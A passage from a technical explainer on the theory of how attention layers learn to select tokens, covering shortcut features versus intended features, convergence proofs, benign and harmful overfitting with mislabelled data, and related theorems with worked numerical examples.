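This has the form of a support vector machine, which separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the gap is between the attention scores of the selected tokens and those of all the others, and is unrelated to the classifier's margin m. If the problem has a solution, increasing the length of p in the direction of that solution makes the attention weight of the selected token in each sequence approach 1.

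The globally optimal token in each sequence is the one with the highest value score. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that if one caps the length of p, finds the p with the lowest loss, and gradually raises the cap, p lines up with the solution for these tokens. However, gradient descent need not find the lowest-loss p at each length. For gradient descent, they prove convergence to the globally optimal token only for a single training sequence whose other tokens all have equal value scores.

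In general, gradient descent may stop at locally optimal tokens. Given a choice of tokens and the matching solution for p, a selected token's neighbours are the tokens whose score gap from it is exactly 1, the smallest the constraints allow. The choice is locally optimal if every selected token has a higher value score than its neighbours, though tokens further away may have higher value scores than the selected one. If p starts with a large enough norm and close enough to the solution's direction, and the learning rate is small enough, p converges to that direction and attention concentrates permanently on the locally optimal tokens.

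### How a wrong choice becomes permanent

A single sequence with three tokens is enough to show this. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Token | Key | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Noise | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Intended | (−1, 1) | 2 |

The intended token is globally optimal. For the shortcut, the shortest p that meets the constraints is (1, 0), which puts the shortcut's score 1 above the noise token's and 2 above the intended token's. The shortcut's only neighbour is the noise token, which has a lower value score, so the shortcut is locally optimal.

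From p = (0, 0), each token starts with a third of the attention and the average value score is 1. The shortcut's score equals this average and the intended token's score is above it, so p moves in the direction (−1, 1) and the intended token ends up with all the attention. The loss approaches 0.127.

From p = (3, 0), the attention weights are 0.950 for the shortcut, 0.047 for the noise token and 0.002 for the intended token. The average value score is 0.955, just below the shortcut's, because the noise token lowers it more than the intended token raises it. The shortcut's score therefore keeps rising. A gradient step changes p by roughly (0.040, 0.002) times the learning rate times g, which widens the shortcut's lead. The loss approaches 0.313 and never gets near 0.127.

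*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes such low-scoring tokens as a barrier between the selected token and the better ones. The barrier can exist even when the shortcut gives the right answer, as it does in this example, though with less confidence than the intended token would. On a minority example, the shortcut's value score is negative, so the shortcut can be locally optimal only if all its neighbours there have even lower value scores. Cases where attention stays on the shortcut permanently are therefore easiest to construct on the majority examples. In the four-token model, by contrast, gradient flow stayed on a long plateau but eventually left it.

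In the same paper, Tarzanagh and colleagues extend the theory to the full matrix that matches queries to keys, and ask when gradient descent avoids settling on tokens that are only locally optimal. They show that attention converges to the best tokens if the first step from a zero matrix raises the best token's score above all others in every sequence, and training then stays in a region where this remains true. In random trials with five sequences of five tokens each, the share of runs that found the globally optimal tokens approached 100 per cent as the number of embedding dimensions grew. They conjecture a general version of this result.

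However, when the best tokens were hard to separate from the rest, gradient descent tended to settle on other tokens that it could separate by a wider gap. Attention may therefore settle on a shortcut token because its key is easy to separate from the others, rather than because its value score is large.

The theory also covers mirror descent, which generalises gradient descent by changing how it measures the size of a step. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* proves that a family of such methods converges to the solution of the same problem with a different measure of length. The algorithm thus affects the direction in which the parameters grow, but the theorem still assumes that training starts close to a locally optimal choice, and shows that it converges to that choice. For ordinary gradient descent, the paper bounds the remaining error in direction after k steps by a multiple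 of (log log k)² / log k, which again shrinks very slowly. Vasudeva and colleagues had proved a much faster rate, k^(−3/4), but only for tokens that are nearly at right angles to one another.

All these results assume a linear classifier after the attention layer. With a nonlinear classifier, the lowest loss may require mixing several tokens, and gradient descent did select several in experiments by Tarzanagh and colleagues.

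### The best training token may be the shortcut

In these theorems, the "optimal" token is the one with the best value score on the training data, given the model's output head. The theorems show that attention narrows to one token, but not that this token carries the feature that determines the label.

Suppose a frozen head gives the intended token a value score of 1 on every sequence, the shortcut 1.5 on majority examples and −1.5 on minority examples, and the noise tokens 0. If r = 1, the shortcut is the globally optimal token in every sequence. Putting all the attention on it reduces the loss to 0.201, compared with 0.313 for the intended token. Global convergence, which is normally desirable, therefore makes the model rely entirely on the shortcut.

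At r = 0.9, the shortcut is the best token in 90 per cent of the sequences and the intended token is the best in the rest. Assume, as in the four-token model, that each token type has one attention score shared by all sequences. The constraints then require

shortcut's score − intended token's score ≥ 1, from the majority examples

intended token's score − shortcut's score ≥ 1, from the minority examples

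No scores satisfy both constraints, so the convergence theorems do not apply. They assume separability, meaning that the optimisation problem has a solution for the tokens in question. Selecting the same token type in every sequence would satisfy the constraints, but neither choice is locally optimal, because the other token has a higher value score in some sequences.

In this case, training the attention scores splits attention between the shortcut and the intended token, leaving none on the noise tokens. The loss is lowest with about 0.29 of the attention on the shortcut and 0.71 on the intended token. The margin is then about 1.15 on majority examples and 0.27 on minority examples, so the classifier gets both groups right.

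Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, prove a result of this kind for one attention layer that predicts the next token. For each training sequence, they draw an arrow from the correct next token to every other token in the input. If the arrows form a cycle, as when A should outrank B in one sequence and the reverse holds in another, neither token has strict priority. Attention then settles on a finite mixture of the tokens in the cycle and suppresses those of lower priority. The shortcut and the intended token form such a cycle here, with the noise tokens below them. The theorem holds from any starting point, but it assumes that the loss is −log of the weight on the correct token and that the head is matched to the embeddings. With other losses or heads, Li and colleagues again found runs that converged to local solutions.

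Minority examples also break an assumption of Varre and colleagues' order theorem. In their model, training has a single target, so more attention on a token always makes its value score grow faster. Minority examples push the shortcut's readout in the opposite direction, and in the four-token run the intended token overtook the shortcut, which the theorem rules out with a single target. The theorem also assumes all tokens are equally quick to learn, while the shortcut in that run had the stronger feature.

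The chosen tokens can be separable again if the keys differ between sequences, as they do in real text. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that, for almost every data set, an attention layer with a full matrix can separate any chosen token in each sequence from the others if the embedding dimension is at least the number of training sequences and at least the sequence length minus one. Attention can then select the shortcut in every majority example and the intended token in every minority example. With the value scores above, this gives a training loss of 0.213, compared with 0.313 when attention always selects the intended token.

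This solution classifies every training sequence correctly but relies on the shortcut in nine out of ten of them. It may distinguish the two groups by incidental details in the training sequences, such as an unusual word. If a new minority example lacks those details and attention goes to the shortcut, the margin is −1.5, so the answer is wrong.

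## Proofs about signal, noise and mislabelled examples

The convergence theorems do not establish whether the token selection learned in training also gives the right answers on new examples. Sakamoto and Sato address this question when some training labels are wrong. Under their assumptions, attention can memorise the wrong labels and still select the right token in new inputs. Memorisation is more dangerous when the data contain a shortcut, because the memorised examples may be the only ones where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

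### A data set with flipped labels

In Sakamoto and Sato's artificial data, the two class signals are perpendicular vectors of equal length, and every token contains d-dimensional random noise. Each input has one relevant token, a few weakly relevant tokens, whose signal is scaled down by a small factor ρ, and irrelevant tokens, which contain only noise. One of the weakly relevant tokens, the confusing token, contains the wrong class's signal. Each label has a small probability η of being wrong.

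The frozen output head gives the two class signals opposite signs, so flipping a label reverses every value score. With ρ = 0.1, the relevant token's value score scaled to 1 and the noise left out, the value scores are:

| Token | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | +1 | −1 |
| Confusing | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Other weakly relevant | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 |

In a mislabelled example, the confusing token is the only one that reliably pushes towards the given label. The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate. Sign gradient descent, which ignores the size of each gradient, needs a separate analysis.

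### When attention memorises

Each training step changes the attention scores in two ways. Correctly labelled examples of a class share a signal vector, so their updates add up and raise the score of that signal wherever it occurs. The noise in an example is unique to it, so updates along that noise affect little besides that example's own scores. Dividing the two growth rates in the theorem gives the relative strength of signal learning and noise memorisation:

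signal learning / noise memorisation ≈ n × SNR²

If SNR² is well above 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, signal learning dominates. Attention moves to the relevant token even in mislabelled examples, so the network does not reproduce the flipped labels. It also classifies new examples correctly with high probability. Sakamoto and Sato call this "not overfitting".

If SNR² is well below 1/n, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones. With enough further training it also classifies new examples correctly, which makes the overfitting benign. When SNR² is lower still, well below 1/√d, chance overlaps between noise vectors outweigh the class signal and the overfitting becomes harmful. Sakamoto and Sato support this last claim with a short argument and an experiment, not a theorem.

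In their experiments with artificial data, they used 20 examples of eight tokens each, with 20 per cent of the labels flipped and ρ = 0.1:

| Dimensions d | Signal length | SNR² | n × SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The three rows show harmful overfitting, benign overfitting and no overfitting. In the last row, training accuracy equals the share of labels that were not flipped. The middle row shows that the boundary is only approximate, because the network memorised every flipped label even though n × SNR² is 4.

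The theorem also requires SNR² to be at least of order d^(−1/4), so the benign case needs d to be much larger than n⁴. With 1,000 training examples, that means more than a trillion dimensions. The experiments showed the same pattern far outside this range, so they are better evidence than the theorem for networks of realistic size.

The boundary also depends on which parts of the network are trained. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, prove that two gradient steps can be enough for benign overfitting, and that a sufficiently large SNR is both necessary and sufficient for it. They train the output head as well as the attention, so the head can also help fit wrong labels. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies training on inputs altered to mislead the network, again with trainable values. It finds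 benign overfitting when n × SNR² is at least of constant order and the alterations are small compared with the signal. At high SNR, these two models overfit harmlessly, whereas one other model does not overfit.

### How a mislabelled example loses its relevant token

The score rule from the worked example explains why this happens in two stages. When memorisation dominates, the noise makes an example's tokens nearly orthogonal, so the rule applies roughly to each token separately. Suppose a mislabelled example has eight tokens, including one relevant, one weakly relevant and one confusing token. With equal attention weights, the average value score is −0.125. The relevant token is 0.875 below this average and all the others are above it, but the confusing token is only 0.225 above. In the first stage, attention therefore mainly moves away from the relevant token.

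Once the relevant token has almost no attention, the average over the other seven tokens is about 0. The confusing token is 0.1 above this average, and the irrelevant tokens are about equal to it. In the second stage, attention slowly concentrates on the confusing token. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the first stage takes time proportional to 1/ρ, and that in the second stage the quantity tracking the confusing token's lead grows at a rate reduced by the factor ρ.

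The second stage requires the faint signal to stand out from the noise. The signal shifted the confusing token's value score by about 1.4 times as much as noise typically did in the benign run, but only about 0.35 times as much in the harmful run. Irrelevant tokens there could by chance fit a flipped label just as well as the confusing token, and attention sometimes settled on one of them.

An example's influence on training depends on its residual and on the factor s(1 − s), where s is the attention weight of its relevant token. The frozen head limits the value scores, and if none exceeds 1, the residual never falls below 0.27. Examples therefore stop contributing mainly because s gets close to 1 or 0.

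As a result, the proportion of wrong labels alone does not determine which group has more influence. Suppose that 95 per cent of the examples are correctly labelled and have reached s = 0.99, while the other 5 per cent are mislabelled and still at s = 0.5. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.0099 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. Multiplying by each group's share of the examples gives 0.0094 and 0.0125, so the mislabelled examples have more total weight. Much of Sakamoto and Sato's proof bounds these ratios throughout training. The mislabelled examples also lose their influence once their s approaches 0.

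### The long wait for generalisation

Memorised noise is no help with a new example, because its noise is different. The network selects the new relevant token only if the score of the class signal exceeds the random scores produced by noise. In the benign regime, Sakamoto and Sato prove that the signal's score grows at least like

n × SNR² × log(training time)

Since n × SNR² is small in this regime, the logarithm has to become large, which takes a time of order exp(1 / (n × SNR²)). This exponential is about 22,000 when n × SNR² is 0.1 and about 485 million when n × SNR² is 0.05. The time needed to fit the training labels does not include this exponential factor.

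Grokking is when a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training set. Someone who stops training as soon as the network fits every label may see poor test accuracy and conclude that the overfitting is harmful, although more training would have made it benign.

### Tests on pretrained transformers

Sakamoto and Sato also tested two pretrained transformers, ViT for images and BERT for text. They reset the weights inside the last attention layer and trained only those for 2,000 passes through the data, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The table gives the training loss followed by the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

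| Data set | n = 20 | n = 200 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.00 / 88.5 | 0.01 / 90.0 | 0.03 / 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.00 / 95.9 | 0.07 / 95.1 | 0.12 / 95.1 |
| AG-news (news topics) | 0.00 / 83.6 | 0.00 / 82.2 | 0.00 / 77.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training set less closely as the number of training examples n grew, which the theorem predicts for a fixed SNR. On MNIST, it fitted nearly all the training examples and test accuracy still improved, which resembles benign overfitting. On AG-news, it fitted all the training labels at every size, but test accuracy fell by six percentage points as the training set grew fiftyfold.

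Sakamoto and Sato interpret the AG-news result as a sign of harmful overfitting. The drop is larger than the variation between runs (standard deviation of one to two points). But they could not control the SNR of real data, so they inferred the regime from the losses and accuracies. The experiment shows that retraining a single attention layer on noisy labels can reduce accuracy, but it does not confirm the location of the theorem's boundary.

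### Theorems in which attention recovers a signal

Several other proofs give favourable results about attention trained on noisy inputs. *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies a task where a single token determines a numerical answer and its position varies from input to input. The relevant token's average lies along a hidden direction, k*, and every other token averages zero. The answer is the dot product of the relevant token with a second direction, v*, plus noise. If the relevant position is random and the sequence is long, the best linear regression does no better than always answering zero.

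The proof shows that gradient descent recovers both directions, except that both may have their signs flipped, which doesn't change the predictions. It uses the exact average loss instead of a finite training set, replaces the softmax with a function applied to each token separately, and assumes that the two trainable vectors start at right angles to each other and to each other's targets. In experiments with more general starting vectors, gradient descent recovered the directions consistently only when the attention function was made less sharp during training.

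*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) restores the softmax to the analysis. It proves that a softmax layer can reach the Bayes risk, the lowest average error any method could achieve on this task, when its parameters match the hidden directions. Linear attention cannot reach this error. The proof concerns the best possible parameters, and numerical experiments suggest that training finds them.

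For classification, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, add a weak signal to a few randomly chosen tokens in the positive examples and leave the negative examples as pure noise. As the number of tokens L grows, linear classifiers need a signal whose strength grows like √L, while for softmax attention anything above √(2 log L) is enough. At L = 1,000, these are about 32 and 3.7. Training starts with every parameter at zero and proceeds as follows:

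1. The first gradient step gives the readout a weak alignment with the signal. The query does not move, because the readout was still zero.
2. The second step uses that readout to turn the query towards or away from the signal.
3. The readout then trains to completion on fresh examples while the query stays fixed.

With enough examples, the query lines up almost exactly with the signal or with its opposite. If it lines up with the opposite, attention moves away from the informative tokens. Which one happens depends on the loss, the learning rates, the share of positive examples and the signal itself. Barnfield and colleagues show how to choose the learning rate of the classifier's constant term so that the query lines up with the signal. The order of events is the same as in the four-token model, where attention could move only after the readouts had begun to learn.

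Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, consider a relevant token with several hidden signal directions. In one simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, one direction kept the same sign in every input, while the other's sign flipped at random. The two signals were equally strong, but both heads aligned with the constant direction by about time 1 and began to separate along the flipping direction only at about time 10. In this model, how consistently a feature appears affects when attention starts to use it. But both features mark the same relevant token, so learning one first does no lasting harm.

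The most recent of these results uses no labels. In *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, Truong (2026) trains a query to maximise the average squared length of the attention output. Some tokens contain a common signal and the rest contain only noise. Truong proves that the query converges to the signal direction or its opposite. In 30 runs, the absolute alignment between the query and the signal direction averaged 0.9965, where 1 is perfect.

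Noise tokens can still receive attention when the query is perfectly aligned. In Truong's formula, such a query gives the informative tokens 73 per cent of the attention when there are equal numbers of informative and noise tokens and both signal strength and softmax sharpness are 1. Truong shows that the noise tokens' share vanishes if informative tokens vastly outnumber them, but uniform attention would have the same effect in that case.

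The query can also settle in the direction opposite to the signal. With equal numbers of the two kinds of token, signal strength 4 and sharpness 2, a direct calculation gives a second local maximum of the objective in that direction, where the informative tokens together receive only about 0.03 per cent of the attention. This contradicts Truong's lemma that the objective always rises as the query turns towards the signal.

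### Why these data sets contain no shortcut

In single-location regression, only the relevant token has a non-zero average. In sparse-token classification, everything except the signal is pure noise. Truong's noise is equally strong in every direction, so the query has no second signal to align with. Sagitova and colleagues allow several signals, but they all occur in the relevant token.

The confusing token in Sakamoto and Sato's data is the closest thing to a rival signal, but it behaves in the opposite way to a shortcut. It points to the given label only when that label is wrong, so its agreement rate is η, and its signal is assumed to be weak. A shortcut with an agreement rate of 0.9 would be a signal that many examples share, so the updates that strengthen a class signal would strengthen the shortcut too.

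These theorems therefore show that attention can separate a repeated signal from random noise, but not that it prefers the signal that determines the label over another that usually agrees with the label.

### Memorised exceptions can make a shortcut last

In the four-token model, which left out memorisation, the minority examples eventually brought attention back to the intended token. With a small training set, the network can instead fit a negative review of a Spielberg film by attending to a word that occurs in no other review, without learning anything from "boring".

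To see the effect, we start from the shortcut-only state at r = 0.9, where the margins are 2.2 on the majority and −2.2 on the minority. Suppose that noise tokens then raise the margin on every minority example to 4. The table gives each group's contribution to the growth of the intended token's readout, calculated as the group's share of the examples times its residual. The entries omit the intended token's attention weight, which would multiply each of them.

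| | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| Minority memorised | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.092 |
| Majority margin also reaches 4 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

The third row follows from the second. Once the minority examples have small residuals, they hardly oppose the growth of the shortcut's readout, so the majority margin rises and the majority residual shrinks as well. This growth would lower the minority margins, so memorisation has to increase enough to offset it.

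Attention also stops returning to the intended token. In a memorised minority example, the noise token has a high value score and receives most of the attention, which raises the average. The intended token's readout is still near zero and falls below that average, so even the small remaining update lowers its score, and the network behaves almost as if r were 1.

Memorising a mislabelled example removes a gradient, as does memorising a minority example, and gradient descent does not distinguish between the two cases. In a mislabelled example, the dominant token is relevant but the label is wrong, so the lost gradient would have weakened the right selection. In a minority example, the label is right but the dominant token is the shortcut, so the lost gradient would have corrected the wrong selection.

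Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested this combination in a classifier without attention. Each input had an intended feature, a shortcut feature that agreed with the label in 90 per cent of training examples, and noise features unique to that example. They made the shortcut five times as large as the intended feature so that the classifier would learn it faster. In one run, with the noise features reduced to almost nothing, the classifier first learned the shortcut, then shifted to the intended feature and became accurate on new minority examples. In the other run, with the noise features present, it fitted all the training data but failed on new minority examples. Since the runs differed only in the noise features, this is good evidence that memorisation caused the failure.

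Their theorem concerns a linear classifier trained with a vanishingly small penalty on large weights, in the limit of many examples. Without noise features, the classifier relies only on the intended feature. With noise features in many dimensions and a large enough shortcut, it fits the training set perfectly, but on new inputs it predicts whatever the shortcut indicates. The loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate local minima, so the theorem describes the end of training and not a plateau. To memorise k exceptions by adjusting its output freely on them, a linear classifier needs at least k noise dimensions.

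Bayat and colleagues treat some memorisation as harmless. In a regression task with noisy targets and no shortcut, they varied the size of the noise features. When these were very small, the network learned the true curve and used the noise features only to fit the remaining errors. When they were ten times larger, the network relied on them so heavily that it only partly learned the curve. This agrees with Sakamoto and Sato's finding that benign overfitting becomes harmful when the noise is stronger relative to the signal.

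Evidence from real images comes from a pretrained image classifier without attention layers, trained on Waterbirds, a data set of land and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. An image's self-influence is how much the network's confidence in that image's label depends on having trained on it. Estimated self-influence was higher for minority images, such as water birds on land, than for majority images, which suggests that the network had memorised more of the minority images.

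They then changed the training loss to give more weight to examples that a separate network, which had not trained on them, got wrong. Self-influence fell, and accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 72.6 to 88.1 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 90.4. With BERT, which does use attention, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9 to 74.6 per cent on sentence pairs where negation words act as a shortcut. These gains fit the memorisation account, but they could also come from the extra weight that the new loss gives directly to minority examples.

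## Proofs that set a shortcut against the intended feature

Several theorems address whether a network first learns a shortcut or the intended feature when many examples contain both. Most concern networks without attention, which usually learn an easy shortcut first. Two recent theorems give conditions under which transformers learn the intended feature first.

### An XOR signal and a one-bit shortcut

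LaBonte and Muthukumar use inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in a fraction r of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

Neither of the first two numbers alone helps predict the label. Film reviews have a similar structure if "enjoyable", "not enjoyable", "boring" and "not boring" are equally common. Neither the adjective nor the negation then predicts the verdict on its own, but a director's name might.

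The network has one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs and multiplies the result by an output weight. SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss. Every batch has new examples, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions. Margalit Glasgow had proved that, without a shortcut, such a network learns XOR from about d times a power of log d examples.

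With the shortcut present, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training of comparable length gives a network that is right on almost all majority examples and wrong on almost all minority examples. Both exceptions shrink at least as fast as a power of 1/d. The theorem requires:

- a minority share 1 − r well below 1/log d
- small initial weights, of size θ
- a learning rate well below 1/log³ d, though not vanishingly small
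- many more than log⁵ d neurons
- batches much larger than d log⁶ d / θ².

Taken literally, these conditions require more than 2,000 neurons and batches of nearly ten billion examples at d = 100 and θ = 0.01. The simulations used 10 neurons, batches of 5,000 and r = 0.9, and still went through the phases the proof describes, so the conditions are probably much stricter than necessary.

### How the shortcut suppresses the signal

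Two quantities explain most of the proof. Let g_maj and g_min be the average residuals of the majority and minority examples, and define

D = r g_maj − (1 − r) g_min

S = r g_maj + (1 − r) g_min

As in the four-token model, the two groups push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions but the signal's weight in the same direction. The shortcut's weight therefore grows in proportion to D and the signal's weight in proportion to S. At the start of training, D is r − ½ and S is ½.

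In a brief opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. From then on the two weights speed up each other's growth, and the shortcut grows exponentially. This phase takes a number of steps of order log log d divided by the learning rate. The signal also grows exponentially, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of the phase, the network's answer is the third number on nearly every input.

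Most of training takes place in the next phase, when the margins cluster around +γ on the majority and −γ on the minority, and γ keeps rising. The majority residual shrinks like exp(−γ), which slows both the shortcut and the signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the signal grows by at most a power of log d during this phase, so it stays far too small to affect the answer.

The condition on the minority share matters only here. The proof follows training until γ is about log log d, when the majority residual is about 1/log d. A minority share much smaller than 1/log d is still too small to counteract the shortcut at that point. The theorem therefore covers training before the two groups balance, and does not show that the network would rely on the shortcut forever.

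### When the minority is large enough to push back

If r is fixed while d grows, D eventually reaches zero at the margin M = ln(r / (1 − r)), the same balance as in the four-token model. The shortcut then stops growing, but S is still 2r(1 − r), so the signal continues to grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this case only for one idealised neuron. Starting from the balance with a small signal weight w, the signal overtakes the shortcut after

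time = ln(√M / w) / (2r(1 − r) M)

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For w = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Agreement rate r | Growth rate of the signal | Time until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.396 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 571 |

The growth rate includes M because this neuron's output weight grew along with the shortcut, and a larger output weight makes the neuron learn the signal faster. A stronger shortcut therefore partly offsets the delay it causes.

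Their simulations of the full network agree with this picture. With a large enough minority share, the shortcut's weights first rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, although some neurons kept the shortcut while others specialised in the signal. A larger minority share produced more signal neurons. There is no full proof for this case.

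Qiu and colleagues had reported the same division of neurons two years earlier. Their features are parities, which extend XOR to more bits. A parity is whether the number of −1s among a chosen set of bits is odd or even. The shortcut was typically a parity of 4 bits and the intended feature a parity of 10.

The slowdown factor 4r(1 − r) also holds in the four-token model. The proof starts from a network that has already fitted the shortcut, and it does not show that training reaches this state.

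In the experiments, the time needed to learn the intended feature changed little with r up to a threshold, then rose sharply. Even at r = 0.99, the network eventually learned the feature perfectly when given unlimited new data. Shortcuts almost as complex as the intended feature still delayed learning.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the network kept the shortcut by retraining only the last layer to predict it, using balanced data. At r of about 0.6, these predictions became less accurate as the network learned the intended feature, so the network was losing the shortcut. At high r, the last layer could still be retrained to predict the shortcut after long training, even with a penalty on large weights.

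Part of the reason is that the shortcut keeps reducing the loss. Suppose the intended feature contributes a margin m_c to every example, and the shortcut adds m_s on majority examples and subtracts it on minority examples. At r = 0.9, the loss is lowest at m_s = 2.20 when m_c is 0, and at m_s = 1.12 when m_c is 4. Qiu and colleagues write that the best m_s falls to zero as m_c grows without limit, but their loss formula gives a limit of ½ ln(r / (1 − r)), or 1.10. The shortcut's share of the total margin does fall to zero, because m_c keeps growing. The slowdown also eases as m_c grows, from a factor of 0.36 to 0.6.

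### When the shortcut takes an early lead

In the XOR theorem, the shortcut is much easier to learn than the signal. Other proofs vary the strengths of the two features, and the factor 2r − 1 appears in most of them for the same reason as in the four-token model. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that, early in training, a shortcut's contribution to a network's output grows linearly with the amount of spurious correlation. If the majority is large enough, the output alone nearly separates majority from minority examples at that stage.

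Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the shortcut to lead the intended feature early in training. They work in the kernel regime, an approximation for very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. If the shortcut's strength times (2r − 1) exceeds the intended feature's strength, training begins with a period in which the expected margin is positive on every majority example and negative on every minority example. The theorem does not specify how long this period lasts.

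This resembles the condition (2r − 1)b > c for attention in the four-token model, but in that model the classifier can get the minority wrong even when attention doesn't favour the shortcut. The early minority margin is negative when (2r − 1)b² > c². With b = 1.5 and c = 1, this happens when r is above 0.72, whereas attention initially favours the shortcut only when r is above 0.83. At r = 0.8, the classifier at first gets the minority wrong while attention moves towards the intended token.

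A single model can produce either winner. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, study an image network without attention that applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the results. One patch contains the intended feature with strength β_c, another the shortcut with strength β_s, and the rest noise. They find that

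- the network learns the shortcut first if β_c³ < (2r − 1) β_s³
- the network learns the intended feature first if β_c > β_s.

The cubes come from the network's activation function, which cubes its input. As a result, each feature's weight grows in proportion to its own square, and a small advantage in growth rate soon becomes a very large one. At r = 0.95, the network learns the shortcut first if the intended feature has less than 96.5 per cent of the shortcut's strength. Neither condition applies between 96.5 and 100 per cent. In a balanced data set, where r is one half, the initial gradient on the shortcut is zero. The theorem covers only early training, up to the point where the network has learned the shortcut and almost nothing of the intended feature.

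Training does not always have a separate shortcut phase. Qiu and colleagues also tried "staircase" features, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones, and the network learned the shortcut and the intended feature at the same time. Some methods for correcting shortcuts identify minority examples by the mistakes of a briefly trained network. On the staircase data, two such methods picked out examples that overlapped poorly with the true minority. For each method, the number of examples in both its set and the true minority, divided by the number in either, stayed below 0.5.

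### A transformer that discards spurious effects

Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They train a simplified transformer on a minimal causal chain that contains both causes and effects of the outcome. An effect can predict the outcome well without determining it. For example, wet umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but not if someone has just washed them.

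They prove that when the causal features are strongly correlated, gradient descent filters out the effects and the trained model relies almost entirely on the causes. They call this Correlation Crowding-Out, and their dominant-coordinate condition characterises when it happens. The mechanism has two parts:

- **Occupation.** The weights along the dominant causal direction grow rapidly while those along other directions remain small.
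- **Crowding-out.** The attention scores line up with directions that separate causes from effects, in favour of the causes, so the effects lose attention.

A linear example, which is not part of the proof, shows how correlation among causes can help. Suppose the outcome is the sum of four causes with equal variance, and an effect has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. If every quantity is scaled to the same variance and all weights start at zero, the first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its feature's correlation with the outcome.

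| Correlation between any two causes | Each cause's correlation with the outcome | Effect's correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

When the causes are uncorrelated, each explains only part of the outcome, so the effect gets the largest weight. When they are strongly correlated, each cause is also a proxy for the others, and every cause gets a larger weight than the effect. In an attention layer, the causes' value scores would then tend to be above average and the effect's below average, so the score rule would move attention from the effect to the causes.

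The result is more surprising when chance also influences the outcome, because the effects then carry information about it that the causes lack. A model using both would predict better on data like the training set, so a preference for causes alone must come from the training process. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the implicit regularisation of gradient descent, which is its tendency to favour some solutions over others without any explicit penalty.

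They prove that training converges to such a predictor and that the predictor generalises. They report the same process in simulations and in real vision and language tasks. These experiments show that crowding-out can occur outside the simplified model, but not how often real data meet the condition. Ordinary training does not always discard a spurious cue. Bayat and colleagues' BERT classifier, for example, did poorly on its worst group.

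### Two rules for finding the same token

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest result for an ordinary one-layer softmax transformer. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and the model has to output the token that followed the first occurrence. The intended solution is an induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it.

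In the training data, the stretch of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger is always as long as the stretch between the triggers. If both are 3 tokens long, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. The model can also learn a positional shortcut, "from position 9, look at position 5". The shortcut works on every training sequence but fails when the two stretches differ in length.

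Kawata and colleagues take one large gradient step on the values and then one on the matrix that matches queries to keys. The resulting matrix is roughly the sum of an induction-head part and a positional part. Training sequences of every length strengthen the induction-head part, but the positional part has a separate association for each length, so training on varied lengths leaves each association weak.

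They measure this with the max-sum ratio. Each length ℓ has a value equal to its share of the training data divided by ℓ, and the ratio is the largest of these values divided by their sum. The shares are divided by ℓ because attention starts out uniform, so each token in a longer sequence has a smaller weight and contributes less to the gradient.

| Lengths in training, all equally common | Max-sum ratio |
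|---|---|
| 3 only | 1.00 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.19 |

With N trigger tokens, the threshold is of order 1/N. Below it, the model answers correctly for every combination of lengths, but above it the model fails on some sequences with unequal stretches. More triggers make the task harder because they split the induction head's signal. Six long lengths do nearly as well as a hundred lengths that include very short ones, so longer sequences can be a more efficient remedy than a wider range of lengths.

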